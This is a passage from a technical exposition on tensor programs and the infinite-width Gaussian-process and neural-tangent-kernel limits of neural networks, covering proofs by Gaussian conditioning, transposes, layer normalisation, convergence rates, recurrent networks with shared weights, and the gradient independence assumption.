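For a fully connected network, MatMul followed by a LinComb line for the bias gives exactly the recursion for $K^{\ell}$ that researchers had derived by hand. The advantage of the general theorem is that the same short argument applies to any architecture whose computation can be written as a program.

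### The proof by Gaussian conditioning

The proof goes through the program line by line. Suppose the theorem holds for all vectors so far and the next line is $g=Wh$. Let the columns of $Y$ be the vectors that the program has already multiplied by $W$, and let the columns of $X$ be the results, so that $X=WY$. Fixing all the existing vectors constrains $W$ only through this equation.

Split $h$ into a part $Yc$, which is a combination of the old vectors, and a remainder $h_\perp$ perpendicular to all of them. We already know what $W$ does to the first part. On the second part $W$ acts like a fresh random matrix $\tilde W$, because the entries of a Gaussian matrix along perpendicular directions are independent. Given the past, $g$ therefore has the same distribution as

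$$Xc+\tilde W h_\perp .$$

The coefficients $c$ depend only on inner products among $h$ and the columns of $Y$. Dividing these products by $n$ gives averages over coordinates, so by the induction hypothesis $c$ tends to fixed numbers. In the example with a reused matrix, $Y$ has the single column $a$, and $c=a\cdot a'/\lVert a\rVert^2$. The coordinates of $\tilde Wh_\perp$ are independent Gaussians with variance $\sigma_W^2\lVert h_\perp\rVert^2/n$, which also converges. So each coordinate of $g$ is a combination of coordinates of earlier vectors, with nearly fixed coefficients, plus independent noise. By a law of large numbers, the noise averages out and leaves an average over earlier vectors, which the induction hypothesis covers.

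Computing $c$ requires inverting $Y^\top Y/n$, and the inverse would blow up if the columns of $Y$ became linearly dependent only in the limit. Yang rules this out for NETSOR programs by proving a property he calls rank stability: if the limit variables satisfy an exact linear relation, the vectors satisfy the same relation once $n$ is large enough. Discontinuous functions pose a second problem, since replacing $c$ by its limit could push many coordinates across a jump. Averaging over the fresh noise before replacing $c$ avoids this by smoothing the function. If there is no fresh noise in the limit, rank stability means that $g$ is a linear combination of earlier vectors and needs no separate treatment.

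Mohsen Bayati and Andrea Montanari had already used a similar argument outside neural network theory in 2011. They analysed approximate message passing, an algorithm that recovers a signal from noisy measurements of its product with a random matrix $W$. Yang (2020) explains in *Tensor Programs III* that the algorithm alternately multiplies by $W$ and its transpose $W^\top$, applying coordinatewise functions in between. It also subtracts the Onsager correction, which accounts for the dependence between $W$ and $W^\top$. Neural networks don't subtract this correction, so a theory of networks that use both $W$ and $W^\top$ has to include it.

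### When a matrix meets its transpose

NETSOR has no transposes, but computing gradients requires them because backpropagation multiplies by $W^\top$ wherever the forward pass multiplied by $W$. The extended language NETSOR⊤ allows both products. Even the simplest case shows that this requires changing the MatMul rule.

Let $x$ now be a vector of $n$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and let $W$ have entries of variance $1/n$. Write out one coordinate of $W^\top Wx$ and separate the terms that contain $x_\alpha$ from the rest:

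$$(W^\top Wx)_\alpha=x_\alpha\sum_{\beta}W_{\beta\alpha}^2+\sum_{\beta}\sum_{\gamma\neq\alpha}W_{\beta\alpha}W_{\beta\gamma}x_\gamma .$$

The first sum has $n$ terms with mean $1/n$, so it tends to 1. The double sum has about $n^2$ uncorrelated terms, each with variance $1/n^2$, and tends to a standard Gaussian independent of $x_\alpha$. Each coordinate of $W^\top Wx$ therefore tends to $x_\alpha$ plus this Gaussian, and the total has variance 2 and a correlation of about 0.71 with $x_\alpha$.

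We cannot treat $W^\top$ as independent of $W$. Doing so would leave only the noise, which has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $x$, so its inner product with $x$ would be only of order $\sqrt n$. The actual inner product of $x$ with $W^\top Wx$ is $\lVert Wx\rVert^2$, which is about $n$.

The general rule splits every product into two parts, $Z^{Wx}=\hat Z^{Wx}+\dot Z^{Wx}$. The Gaussian part $\hat Z^{Wx}$ follows the old MatMul rule, as if the program had never used $W^\top$. The correction is

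$$\dot Z^{Wx}=\sigma_W^2\sum_{y}Z^{y}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z^{x}}{\partial \hat Z^{W^\top y}}\right],$$

where the sum runs over the earlier vectors $y$ whose products $W^\top y$ went into computing $x$. The derivative measures how strongly $x$ responds to $W^\top y$. The same rule holds with $W$ and $W^\top$ exchanged.

With a nonlinear function between the two products, as in $W^\top\varphi(Wx)$ with $\sigma_W=1$, the correction is $\mathbb{E}[\varphi'(Z^{Wx})]\,Z^x$. For ReLU, the average slope is 1/2, so the result is $x/2$ plus noise of variance 1/2. For the absolute value, the slopes $+1$ and $-1$ cancel, so the correction vanishes and the independence argument happens to give the right answer. A step function has no ordinary derivative at its jump, but Yang defines the expected derivative through Stein's lemma, by which $\mathbb{E}[\varphi'(G)]=\mathbb{E}[G\varphi(G)]$ for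 a standard Gaussian $G$. For a step from 0 to 1, this gives about 0.40.

With this rule, Yang proves a master theorem for every NETSOR⊤ program whose functions grow no faster than a polynomial, a stricter limit than the one for NETSOR. The proof again conditions on the earlier vectors, but this now constrains both $W$ and $W^\top$. The fresh noise is therefore confined to slightly fewer than $n$ dimensions, and its coordinates are weakly correlated. Yang proves a law of large numbers for this case.

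Yang tests the new rule by re-deriving Wigner's semicircle law, which gives the distribution of the eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix. Let $S=W+W^\top$, where the entries of $W$ have variance $1/(2n)$. For a standard Gaussian vector $z$, the average of the $k$th powers of the eigenvalues is close to $z\cdot S^kz/n$, which a program can compute. In $S^2z$, the terms $WW^\top z$ and $W^\top Wz$ each contribute a correction of $z/2$, so the mean squared eigenvalue is 1. Without the corrections it would be zero, which is impossible for a nonzero symmetric matrix. Higher even powers give 2, 5, 14 and so on, the known moments of the semicircle.

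The theorem also justifies an assumption about a network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a later layer with respect to an earlier one. In a fully connected network, the Jacobian is a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices that hold the slopes $\varphi'(u_i)$. If its singular values are close to 1, gradients pass through a deep network almost undistorted. Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues had calculated the distribution of these singular values by assuming that the two kinds of matrix are asymptotically free, the analogue of independence for large random matrices. They had checked this assumption only by simulation, and it looks doubtful because the slopes depend on the weights. Yang proves that it holds at initialisation for any architecture representable in NETSOR⊤ with polynomially bounded functions.

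### Layer normalisation and NETSOR+

Batch normalisation fits into plain NETSOR, but layer normalisation does not, although the two look alike. Layer normalisation takes one example and rescales it across all the neurons of a layer:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)_\alpha=\frac{h_\alpha-\nu}{s},\qquad \nu=\frac1n\sum_{\beta=1}^{n}h_\beta,\qquad s^2=\frac1n\sum_{\beta=1}^{n}(h_\beta-\nu)^2 .$$

Every output coordinate of layer normalisation depends on all $n$ input coordinates, but a Nonlin function takes a fixed number of variables. Yang therefore extended the language to NETSOR+, in which a program can compute the average of a function over coordinates, store it as a scalar, and pass it to a later function as a parameter. By the master theorem, these averages tend to constants. In the limit, layer normalisation subtracts one fixed number and divides by another, so one can treat it as an ordinary Nonlin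 line.

This substitution requires the function to depend continuously, in a suitable sense, on the parameter at its limiting value. In Yang's counterexample, $\psi(z;\theta)$ is 1 if $\theta z\neq0$ and 0 otherwise, and $\theta=1/n$. For Gaussian coordinates the average of $\psi$ is 1 at every width, but substituting the limit $\theta=0$ gives 0. Layer normalisation meets the condition as long as the limiting $s$ is not zero. Yang proved rank stability for NETSOR, but it is an assumption in NETSOR+, because vectors that are linearly independent at every finite width can become dependent in the limit if a scalar shrinks to zero.

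Layer normalisation turns the covariance matrix of the activation vectors for different inputs into their correlation matrix. When applied after ReLU, it subtracts the positive mean that would otherwise give perpendicular inputs a correlation of 0.318, so their correlation stays at zero. Attention scores divided by $n$ are also averages over coordinates, like the mean and variance used in layer normalisation.

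### Skeletons, surfaces and other weight distributions

In 2016, before Yang's work, Amit Daniely, Roy Frostig and Yoram Singer sought a general result by describing architectures as computation skeletons. A skeleton is a graph without cycles in which each node stands for a group of neurons and the connections show which groups feed which. Replicating the neurons at every node produces a wide network, whose limiting kernel can be calculated node by node in graph order. This covers many feedforward layouts at once. However, each connection has its own independent weights, so a skeleton can describe which pixels feed which neurons in a convolutional network but not the filter that all positions share. For the same reason, it can't describe recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step. Yang notes that the activation functions also had to be either ReLU or twice differentiable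 with bounded values and derivatives.

Muça Cirone, Hamdan and Salvi (2024) do not use conditioning in *Genus Expansion for Non-Linear Random Matrix Ensembles with Applications to Neural Networks*. They assume that every activation function is a polynomial, so the whole network can be multiplied out into a sum of products of weights, whose terms they index by trees. By Wick's principle, the expected value of a product of Gaussian variables is a sum over all ways of pairing them up. Each pairing glues together edges of the tree to form a new graph, in which every vertex stands for an index that runs over the $n$ neurons of a layer. The power of $n$ increases with the number of vertices that remain.

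We can find the largest terms by drawing each graph on a surface and using Euler's formula, $V-E+F=2-2g$, where $V$, $E$ and $F$ count vertices, edges and faces and the genus $g$ is the number of holes in the surface. For given numbers of edges and faces, each extra hole removes two vertices and so reduces the term by a factor of $n^2$. The calculation of $W^\top Wx$ was a small case of this counting, where $x_\alpha$ survived because $W_{\beta\alpha}$ paired with itself.

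The method gives a new proof of the Gaussian process limit for feedforward networks. It also gives formulas for all the moments of the Jacobian's squared singular values, of which only the first two were known before. For the NTK at initialisation, Muça Cirone and colleagues find that the expected squared error falls like $1/n$, so the typical error falls like $1/\sqrt n$. The method does not yet cover activations that are not polynomials, such as tanh and ReLU. They expect an approximation argument to extend it to these functions but have not supplied one. Their networks also have a separate matrix for each layer, so in this respect the method is much less general than tensor programs.

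Its results hold for any symmetric weight distribution with finite moments, even when most of the weights are zero. If each weight is kept with probability $p$, the Gaussian process limit holds as long as the average number of remaining connections per neuron, $np$, grows without bound as the width $n$ increases. With $p=1/\sqrt n$, for example, a neuron in a layer of width 10,000 keeps about 100 of its 10,000 incoming connections.

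Both of Yang's master theorems require Gaussian matrices, because the proof relies on perpendicular parts of $W$ being independent, and this fails for other distributions. If every weight is $+1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$, knowing one product $Wa$ can restrict the individual weights in complicated ways. Yang expected non-Gaussian weights to give the same limits and suggested proving it by replacing the weights one at a time, as Hanin later did for fully connected networks. In 2022 Eugene Golikov and Greg Yang extended the tensor-program theory to non-Gaussian weights. Muça Cirone and colleagues also cite Gaussian process limits for fully connected networks whose weights need not be independent, including orthogonal matrices and a broader class of "pseudo-iid" weights that includes structured sparse ones.

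### How quickly programs approach their limits

The master theorem guarantees convergence but does not bound the error at any particular width. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, bound this error for NETSOR programs in Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average gap between paired random draws, one from each distribution, when the pairing makes that average as small as possible.

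They compare two ways of running the same program. One uses actual random matrices, and the other replaces every matrix product by its Gaussian limit. Write $h^\ell$ and $\bar h^\ell$ for the vectors that the two runs produce at line $\ell$, and $n_\ell$ for their length. If every function in the program is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, then

$$\mathcal W_p\left(\Big(\frac{h^\ell}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}\Big)_{\ell},\Big(\frac{\bar h^\ell}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}\Big)_{\ell}\right)\le c\sum_{m}\frac{1}{\sqrt m},$$

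where $m$ runs over the hidden widths and $p\ge1$ fixes how heavily the distance weighs large gaps. The narrowest layer dominates the sum. With two layers of 10,000 neurons and one of 100, the sum is 0.12, and the narrow layer accounts for 0.10 of it.

The proof goes through the program line by line, as Yang's does. At each matrix product, Agazzi and colleagues use the same fresh noise in both runs, so the only new error comes from small differences in the coefficients and the noise variance. Because the next function is Lipschitz, it can magnify the error by at most a constant factor. ReLU and tanh are Lipschitz, but the master theorem also allows step functions and $u^2$, which are not. A second result gives a bound of the same order for the error in the kernel. For programs with Lipschitz functions, this proves the $1/\sqrt n$ rate that Yang had measured in simulations.

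For fully connected networks, a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ already existed, and Trevisan improved it to $1/n$ in 2023. At width 1,000, $1/\sqrt n$ is about 0.032 and $1/n$ is 0.001. The faster rate holds even though the kernel of a single network is off by about $1/\sqrt n$. Roughly, the output variance is slightly too large in some random networks and slightly too small in others, and over the whole distribution these deviations cancel to first order, leaving an error of the order of their squares, which is $1/n$. The new theorem proves a slower rate than Trevisan's but also covers recurrent networks and other programs that share weights. It gives only an upper bound, so these programs may converge faster.

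The bound is also hard to turn into a recommended width, because the constant $c$ depends on the program, the functions and the inputs, and may be large for long programs. The language has no transposes, so the bound applies to the forward pass but not to gradients. Agazzi and colleagues extend the bound to normalisation and to attention with scores divided by $n$, using a restricted version of NETSOR+ whose only averages are inner products between vectors. For this extension, they assume that no pre-activation vector becomes a linear combination of the others in the limit.

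### What remains for the user

To find the limit of a new architecture, the user first has to write it as a tensor program, choosing which dimensions grow, which stay fixed, and how the size of each quantity depends on $n$. The theorem does not determine these choices. Training with adaptive optimisers does not fit the languages described here and needs a larger one, NE⊗OR⊤. Some state-space models fall outside the framework.

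The expectations in the theorem must still be evaluated. For fully connected ReLU networks they have a short formula, but in other cases they are integrals in many dimensions. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network that multiplies its state by learned factors at each step, the kernel contains products of these factors over time. The integral can have as many dimensions as there are time steps, or more when comparing two sequences, and Yang calls it "hopeless" for general functions. Replacing tanh and the sigmoid with similar functions built from the error function makes it manageable. The integral then equals the probability that every coordinate of a certain Gaussian vector is positive, which standard software can estimate. Batch normalisation with a batch of 32 leads to a 32-dimensional integral. For ReLU, this reduces to one dimension within a batch and two between batches,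 but the reduction comes from a separate paper on batch normalisation, not from the master theorem.

Even when a kernel is easy to compute, its implications for the network still have to be worked out. For a tanh network, the rules for limit variables give the map from one layer's correlation to the next, but it took separate work to relate that map to how deep the network can be and still train.

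## Recurrent networks, where the same weights are used at every step

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a state, a vector of $n$ activations that it updates after each item. In the simplest version, the pre-activation and the state at step $t$ are

$$u^t=Wh^{t-1}+Vx^t+b,\qquad h^t=\varphi(u^t),$$

where $x^t$ is the input at that step and $W$, $V$ and $b$ never change. Written out over $T$ steps, this is a network of depth $T$ that uses one matrix in every layer, so the layer-by-layer derivation fails at the second product with $W$. Physicists had a way to handle the repeated matrix long before tensor programs existed.

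### The chaotic network of 1988

In *Chaos in Random Neural Networks* (1988), Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers studied a random network that runs in continuous time without any input. Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias (2017), in *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks*, write the model as

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=-x_i+\sum_{j=1}^{n}J_{ij}\tanh(x_j),$$

with fixed, independent Gaussian weights of mean zero and variance $g^2/n$. The term $-x_i$ pulls each neuron towards zero, and $g$ measures the strength of the coupling that works against it.

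For large $n$, the sum that a neuron receives behaves like a Gaussian random function of time, $\eta(t)$, with covariance

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta(t)\eta(s)]=g^2\,\mathbb{E}[\tanh x(t)\tanh x(s)].$$

NETSOR has the same rule for two products with one matrix. Here the rule for $\eta$ involves $x$, and $x$ follows $dx/dt=-x+\eta$, so the two equations must be solved together. This is dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), which replaces the whole network with one typical neuron, driven by noise with the statistics that such neurons produce. The original letter contains only the main steps, and *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) gives the full derivation.

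Once the activity has settled into a steady state, the covariance $c(\tau)$ between a neuron's values at two times $\tau$ apart satisfies

$$c''(\tau)=c(\tau)-g^2\,\mathbb{E}[\tanh x(t+\tau)\tanh x(t)].$$

Since $x$ is Gaussian, the expectation depends only on $c(\tau)$ and the variance $c(0)$. This leaves an ordinary differential equation for $c(\tau)$, and requiring $c(\tau)$ to decay to zero at large $\tau$ fixes $c(0)$. The activity dies out when $g<1$ and fluctuates forever when $g>1$. Just above $g=1$, the fluctuations are small and slow.

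To see whether the fluctuations are chaotic, one follows two copies of the network with the same weights and almost the same starting state. The maximum Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the rate at which the distance between them grows, as $e^{\lambda t}$. The theory gives $\lambda=-1+\sqrt{1-E_0}$, where $E_0$ is the lowest eigenvalue of the operator

$$-\frac{d^2}{d\tau^2}+1-g^2\,\mathbb{E}[\tanh'x(t+\tau)\tanh'x(t)].$$

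In a silent network every slope is 1, so $E_0=1-g^2$ and $\lambda=g-1$. The silent state therefore becomes unstable once $g$ exceeds 1, and the fluctuating state that replaces it also has a positive exponent. Sompolinsky and colleagues also argued that the number of positive exponents, one for each independent direction in which nearby states separate, is proportional to $n$. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) derives the full set of exponents at large $n$ and confirms this.

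Reusing $J$ is essential here. If the network drew fresh weights for every short interval $\Delta$, each interval would add a variance of order $\Delta^2$. The $1/\Delta$ intervals in a unit of time would add only order $\Delta$ in total, which vanishes as $\Delta$ shrinks, so the activity would die out at every $g$. With fixed weights, successive contributions are correlated and add up.

Schuecker and colleagues added an independent white-noise input to each neuron and found that the noise suppresses chaos. With noise of strength $\sigma^2=0.125$, chaos starts only at $g=1.48$. In a range of $g$ below that point, small differences can grow briefly but eventually disappear. A linear readout of the network's state recovers past inputs best in this range.

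### Giving every step its own weights

Chen, Pennington and Schoenholz (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs*, asked how long a recurrent network retains an input, and which initialisations allow it to train. They acknowledged that reusing $W$ violates the central limit theorem, and did the calculation as if each step had its own matrix. For two input sequences $x^t$ and $\tilde x^t$ with $d$ coordinates per item, the covariance of the pre-activations then follows the fully connected recursion with one extra term:

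$$K^t=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(U)\varphi(\tilde U)]+\sigma_{\mathrm{in}}^2\,\frac{x^t\cdot\tilde x^t}{d}+\sigma_b^2 ,$$

where $U$ and $\tilde U$ have the covariance from step $t-1$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{in}}^2/d$ is the variance of the entries of $V$. The correlation between the two states approaches a fixed value exponentially, over a number of steps that plays the part of the depth scale in a deep network.

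If the two sequences differ only in their first item, this time scale diverges at the edge of chaos, as it does in a deep network. If later items also differ, they keep pushing the states apart, so a correlation of 1 is no longer a fixed point. The time scale is then finite for every choice of variances, as it is in deep networks with dropout.

To test this, Chen and colleagues fed a whole MNIST digit into the network at the first step, followed by 10 to 1,000 steps of random input, and trained it to name the digit at the end. When each step had its own weights, the longest trainable sequence closely matched the predicted time scale. When the steps shared weights, as in a real recurrent network, the numbers shifted but the overall pattern remained.

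They also studied a gated network of their own design, the minimalRNN. It transforms each input into a vector $z^t$ of length $n$ and mixes it with the old state, neuron by neuron:

$$h^t=s^t\odot h^{t-1}+(1-s^t)\odot z^t,\qquad s^t=\mathrm{sigmoid}(Wh^{t-1}+Vz^t+b).$$

The gate $s^t$ holds numbers between 0 and 1, and a neuron with a gate near 1 keeps its old value. In simulations with 8,192 neurons, shared and separate weights gave similar correlations for many settings, but the correlations diverged deep in the chaotic phase. Yang called separate weights a "fantastic approximation" for simple recurrent networks and a less good one for gated networks.

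### When sharing changes the limit

In a simple recurrent network, the covariance between two inputs at step $t$ depends only on their covariance at step $t-1$. Correlations between different steps exist but do not affect this recursion. Yang used this to prove that shared and separate weights give the same limit at each step, for any fixed number of steps. The master theorem allows step functions, so the same reasoning justifies Amari's equation for the distance between two states of a binary network, provided the weights are Gaussian with mean zero and the number of steps is fixed.

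Yang's corollary goes further and treats the steps of a simple recurrent network as uncorrelated, which is true only in special cases. In the earlier ReLU example, two successive layers that shared a matrix had covariance $1/\pi$. *Unified field theoretical approach to deep and recurrent neuronal networks* (Segadlo, Epping and colleagues, 2021) shows that the correlations vanish if $\varphi$ is odd (like tanh), the input arrives only at the first step, and the steps share no bias.

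The two limits can differ even at a single step when a network adds its old state back in. Yang's simplest example is a residual network with shared weights, $h^t=h^{t-1}+W\varphi(h^{t-1})$. Take $\varphi$ to be the identity, give the entries of $W$ variance $1/n$, and start from a random vector $x$ with mean square 1. After two steps the state is

$$(I+W)(I+W)x=x+2Wx+W^2x .$$

In the limit, $x$, $Wx$ and $W^2x$ are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1, so the state $x+2Wx+W^2x$ has mean square $1+4+1=6$. With separate matrices, the state is $x+W_1x+W_2x+W_2W_1x$, whose four uncorrelated terms give a mean square of 4. The results differ because $W_1x$ and $W_2x$ are independent and together contribute 2, while sharing the weights replaces them with $2Wx$, which contributes 4.

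After $t$ steps, the coefficient of $W^kx$ is the binomial coefficient $\binom tk$. The squares of these coefficients sum to $\binom{2t}{t}$, whereas the sum is $2^t$ when each step has separate weights.

| Steps | Mean square, shared weights | Mean square, separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 |
| 5 | 252 | 32 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 1,024 |

After ten steps, a calculation that assumes separate weights at each step underestimates the mean square by a factor of 180. In long networks with shared weights, each further step multiplies the mean square by nearly 4.

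Gated networks also carry the old state forward, multiplying $h^{t-1}$ by a gate $s^t$. Chen and colleagues' calculation treats the two as independent, but $h^{t-1}$ depends on the previous gate, and the same $W$ produced both gates. A neuron whose gate was open at one step is therefore more likely to have it open at the next, and the separate-weight theory leaves this out.

Yang's general theorem includes these correlations. Yang tested it on a 1,000-neuron long short-term memory network (LSTM), a gated network with a separate memory cell. The network ran for 100 steps on zero inputs, and Yang measured the size of the gradient of the last output with respect to the hidden state at each of the last 20 steps. For two different random initialisations, the predicted curves were so close to the measured averages that the two could not be told apart on the plot. This is strong evidence that the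 limit is accurate at an ordinary width, although zero inputs and 20 steps make an easier test than a real training sequence.

### What a gate contributes

Chen and colleagues' approximate theory was still useful, because it showed why gated networks are easier to train. For two sequences with the same inputs and slightly different states, each step multiplies the mean squared difference by

$$\chi=\mathbb{E}[s^2]+\sigma_w^2(Q+R)\,\mathbb{E}[(s')^2],$$

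where $s$ is the gate's value, $s'$ is the slope of the sigmoid, and $Q$ and $R$ are the mean squares of the state and the transformed input. The first term is the difference that the gate passes on directly. The second is the difference that arises because the two states produce slightly different gates.

Raising the average gate bias pushes $s$ towards 1 and $s'$ towards 0, so $\chi$ tends to 1 at any weight variance. The time scale then becomes arbitrarily long, even when the two sequences have different inputs. A simple recurrent network has no parameter with this effect. If the gate's pre-activation stayed at its average, a bias of 4 would give $s=0.982$ and, from the first term alone, a time scale of about 28 steps. A bias of 8 would give about 1,500 steps.

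The gate also helps keep the singular values of the Jacobian close to 1. A simple tanh network achieves this only if its weight matrices are orthogonal, it is at the edge of chaos, and its pre-activations are small. This holds even when the weights are shared across steps, because in a linear network the singular values of $W^T$ and of a product of $T$ independent matrices have the same limiting distribution. In the minimalRNN, a large gate bias is enough, and Gaussian matrices work as well as orthogonal ones.

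Chen and colleagues used these formulas to derive an initialisation with $\chi=1$, which they tested on MNIST digits read as sequences of 196 or 784 steps. On the shorter sequences, a simple recurrent network reached 90% test accuracy after 750 updates with this initialisation, and after more than 16,000 with a common one that uses unit variances. On the longer sequences, neither the simple nor the gated network learned from the common initialisation, but both learned from the new one, the gated network about three times as fast. The general theorem gives the exact limit for a gated network with shared weights, but Chen and colleagues had to analyse a particular architecture to identify the gate bias as the quantity to adjust.

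### Outputs for sentences of different lengths

A recurrent network can produce an output after every item, so the number of outputs depends on the length of the input. Yang extended the definition of a Gaussian process to cover this by requiring that, for any finite set of inputs, all the outputs be jointly Gaussian, however many each input produces. In Yang's example, a simple recurrent network reads two sentences and outputs one number per word. The second sentence is "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", and the first is the same without "quick" and "lazy". This gives 7 outputs for the first sentence and 9 for the second, so the kernel is a $16\times16$ matrix.

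Correlations between steps now matter even without gates. To compare step $i$ of one sentence with step $j$ of the other, the recursion needs the covariance between steps $i-1$ and $j-1$, then between $i-2$ and $j-2$, and so on back to the start of one sentence. The covariance between the final outputs depends on the pairs dog–dog, the–lazy, over–the, and so on back to the–brown. The extra word "lazy" misaligns every earlier pair. If each step had its own $W$, step 7 of one sentence and step 9 of the other would use independent matrices, and their pre-activations would be correlated only through the current words and any shared bias.

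Yang ran the example with 1,000 neurons and many random initialisations, and plotted the network's last output for one sentence against its last output for the other. The points formed a Gaussian cloud that matched the predicted one. The plot shows two of the 16 outputs, and the theorem also covers the other 14.

### Finite width and long sequences

Segadlo and colleagues compare deep and recurrent networks with methods from statistical field theory. They write the distribution of the outputs as an integral over all weights and activations, and carry out the integral over the weights. The result depends on the activations only through averages over neurons,

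$$C^{(a,b)}=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(u_i^{a-1})\,\varphi(u_i^{b-1}),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are layers or time steps. The exponent in the integral is proportional to $n$, so at large $n$ a single value of each average dominates. In this calculation the two architectures differ in only one respect. A recurrent network has a $C^{(a,b)}$ for every pair of steps, while a deep network with separate weights and biases has only those with $a=b$. If one reads the output at a single step, the two kernels are identical, and so are the Bayesian predictions. Reading outputs at several steps brings the correlations between steps into the kernel.

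The two architectures also differ at finite width. In simulations with ReLU, recurrent networks of about 15 steps or more were further from the Gaussian limit than deep networks of the same width and depth. A recurrent network has only $n^2$ independent recurrent weights, whereas a deep network has $n^2$ per layer. Segadlo and colleagues calculated the corrections of order $1/n$ and found that a disturbance in the input fades at the same rate in both architectures. For ReLU, it is multiplied by $\sigma_w^2/2$ at each step. Fluctuations from finite width are larger in the recurrent network, because fluctuations in the correlations between steps contribute to them.

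Infinite-width results that fix the number of steps may not describe long sequences at finite width. In a linear recurrent network with weight variance $1/n$, the state after $L$ steps without input is $W^Lx$. In the infinite-width limit, this state keeps the same mean square for every fixed $L$, as it would with a separate matrix at each step. At finite width, it should eventually grow or shrink exponentially along the eigenvector of $W$ with the largest eigenvalue. Yang reconciles the two by noting that the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 by at most about $1/\sqrt n$, and that the part of $x$ along such eigenvectors shrinks as $n$ grows. The exponential effect therefore takes more steps to appear in wider networks.

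*Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences* (2025) shows that, with complex Gaussian weights and random inputs at every step, a sequence length of order $\sqrt n$ is enough for the state to explode. For widths $n$ of 1,000 and 10,000, $\sqrt n$ is about 32 and 100, while long-range reasoning tasks can have thousands of steps. The infinite-width limit at fixed length predicts only slow growth, so it does not predict the explosion. In experiments on such tasks, the state exploded under the standard initialisation, while a version with rescaled weights stayed stable and trained.

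## Gradients and the neural tangent kernel

Backpropagation uses the transpose of every hidden weight matrix, and the example of $W^\top Wx$ showed that a matrix and its transpose are not independent. Researchers who calculated gradients by hand treated the two as independent anyway, and their predictions matched simulations. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is an inner product of gradients, so deriving it shows where this assumption is used and when it fails.

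### The kernel as a sum over layers

We consider a fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers, activations $a^\ell=\varphi(u^\ell)$, and a single output neuron, which we count as layer $L+1$. If gradient descent adjusted the matrices $W^\ell$ directly, the kernel would grow in proportion to $n$. The NTK parametrization avoids this by writing $W^\ell=\sigma_w\omega^\ell/\sqrt n$ and $b^\ell=\sigma_b\beta^\ell$ and training $\omega$ and $\beta$, which start as standard Gaussians. This leaves the distribution of the network's initial outputs unchanged.

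Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, splits the kernel into one contribution per layer. By the chain rule, the gradient for a single weight is a product of a forward and a backward quantity:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\omega_{ij}^{\ell}}=\frac{\sigma_w}{n}\,g_i^{\ell}\,a_j^{\ell-1},\qquad g^{\ell}=\sqrt n\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u^{\ell}} .$$

The factor $\sqrt n$ keeps the coordinates of $g^\ell$ at a size of order 1. To get the layer's contribution to the NTK, multiply the gradients for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and sum over $i$ and $j$. The double sum factorises:

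$$\sigma_w^2\;\frac{a^{\ell-1}(x)\cdot a^{\ell-1}(x')}{n}\;\frac{g^{\ell}(x)\cdot g^{\ell}(x')}{n}.$$

The biases contribute $\sigma_b^2$ times the same backward factor. Together, the forward parts are the covariance of the layer's pre-activations, which tends to $K^\ell(x,x')$. If the backward factor tends to some number $D^\ell(x,x')$, then

$$\Theta(x,x')\;\longrightarrow\;\sum_{\ell=1}^{L+1}K^{\ell}(x,x')\,D^{\ell}(x,x'),\qquad D^{L+1}=1 .$$

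The recursion for $K^\ell$ is the familiar one for the forward pass. For $D^\ell$ we need the backward step,

$$g^{\ell}=\varphi'(u^{\ell})\odot (W^{\ell+1})^{\top}g^{\ell+1},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The vector $g^{\ell+1}$ contains the slopes $\varphi'(u^{\ell+1})$, and $u^{\ell+1}$ came from multiplying by $W^{\ell+1}$. The central limit theorem therefore does not apply directly to the product with the transpose. The gradient independence assumption is to replace $(W^{\ell+1})^\top$ by a fresh, independent matrix at this point. The product is then Gaussian with covariance $\sigma_w^2D^{\ell+1}$ and independent of the slopes $\varphi'(u^\ell)$, so

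$$D^{\ell}(x,x')=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi'(U)\varphi'(U')\big]\,D^{\ell+1}(x,x'),$$

where $U$ and $U'$ have the covariance $K^\ell$. When $x=x'$ and the variance has settled, the factor is $\chi$, the number that decides whether nearby inputs move together or apart. At the edge of chaos, gradients therefore keep their average size on the way back. Schoenholz and colleagues found that calculations of this kind made good predictions, and Yang and Schoenholz stated the assumption explicitly in 2017.

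For a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2=2$ and no biases, the factor is $1-\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs' pre-activations at that layer. Take two perpendicular inputs, three hidden layers and pre-activations of variance 1:

| Weights | Forward term $K$ | Backward term $D$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 0.318 | 0.401 | 0.128 |
| Layer 3 | 0.494 | 0.664 | 0.328 |
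| Output | 0.605 | 1 | 0.605 |

The kernel between the two inputs is the sum of the last column, 1.06. For an input paired with itself, every term is 1 and the kernel is 4. A small gradient step on one input therefore changes the output at the other about 27% as much as it changes the output at the first. If only the output layer were trained, only the last row would count and the figure would be 60%, which is the NNGP correlation. In this example, training the lower layers too makes the two outputs change more independently.

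### Why the assumption usually works

Yang gives a condition, the Simple GIA Check, under which the gradient independence assumption (GIA) leads to the correct kernel. Although the assumption is about the hidden matrices, the condition is on the output weights, which must have mean zero, be independent of all other parameters, and appear nowhere else in the network.

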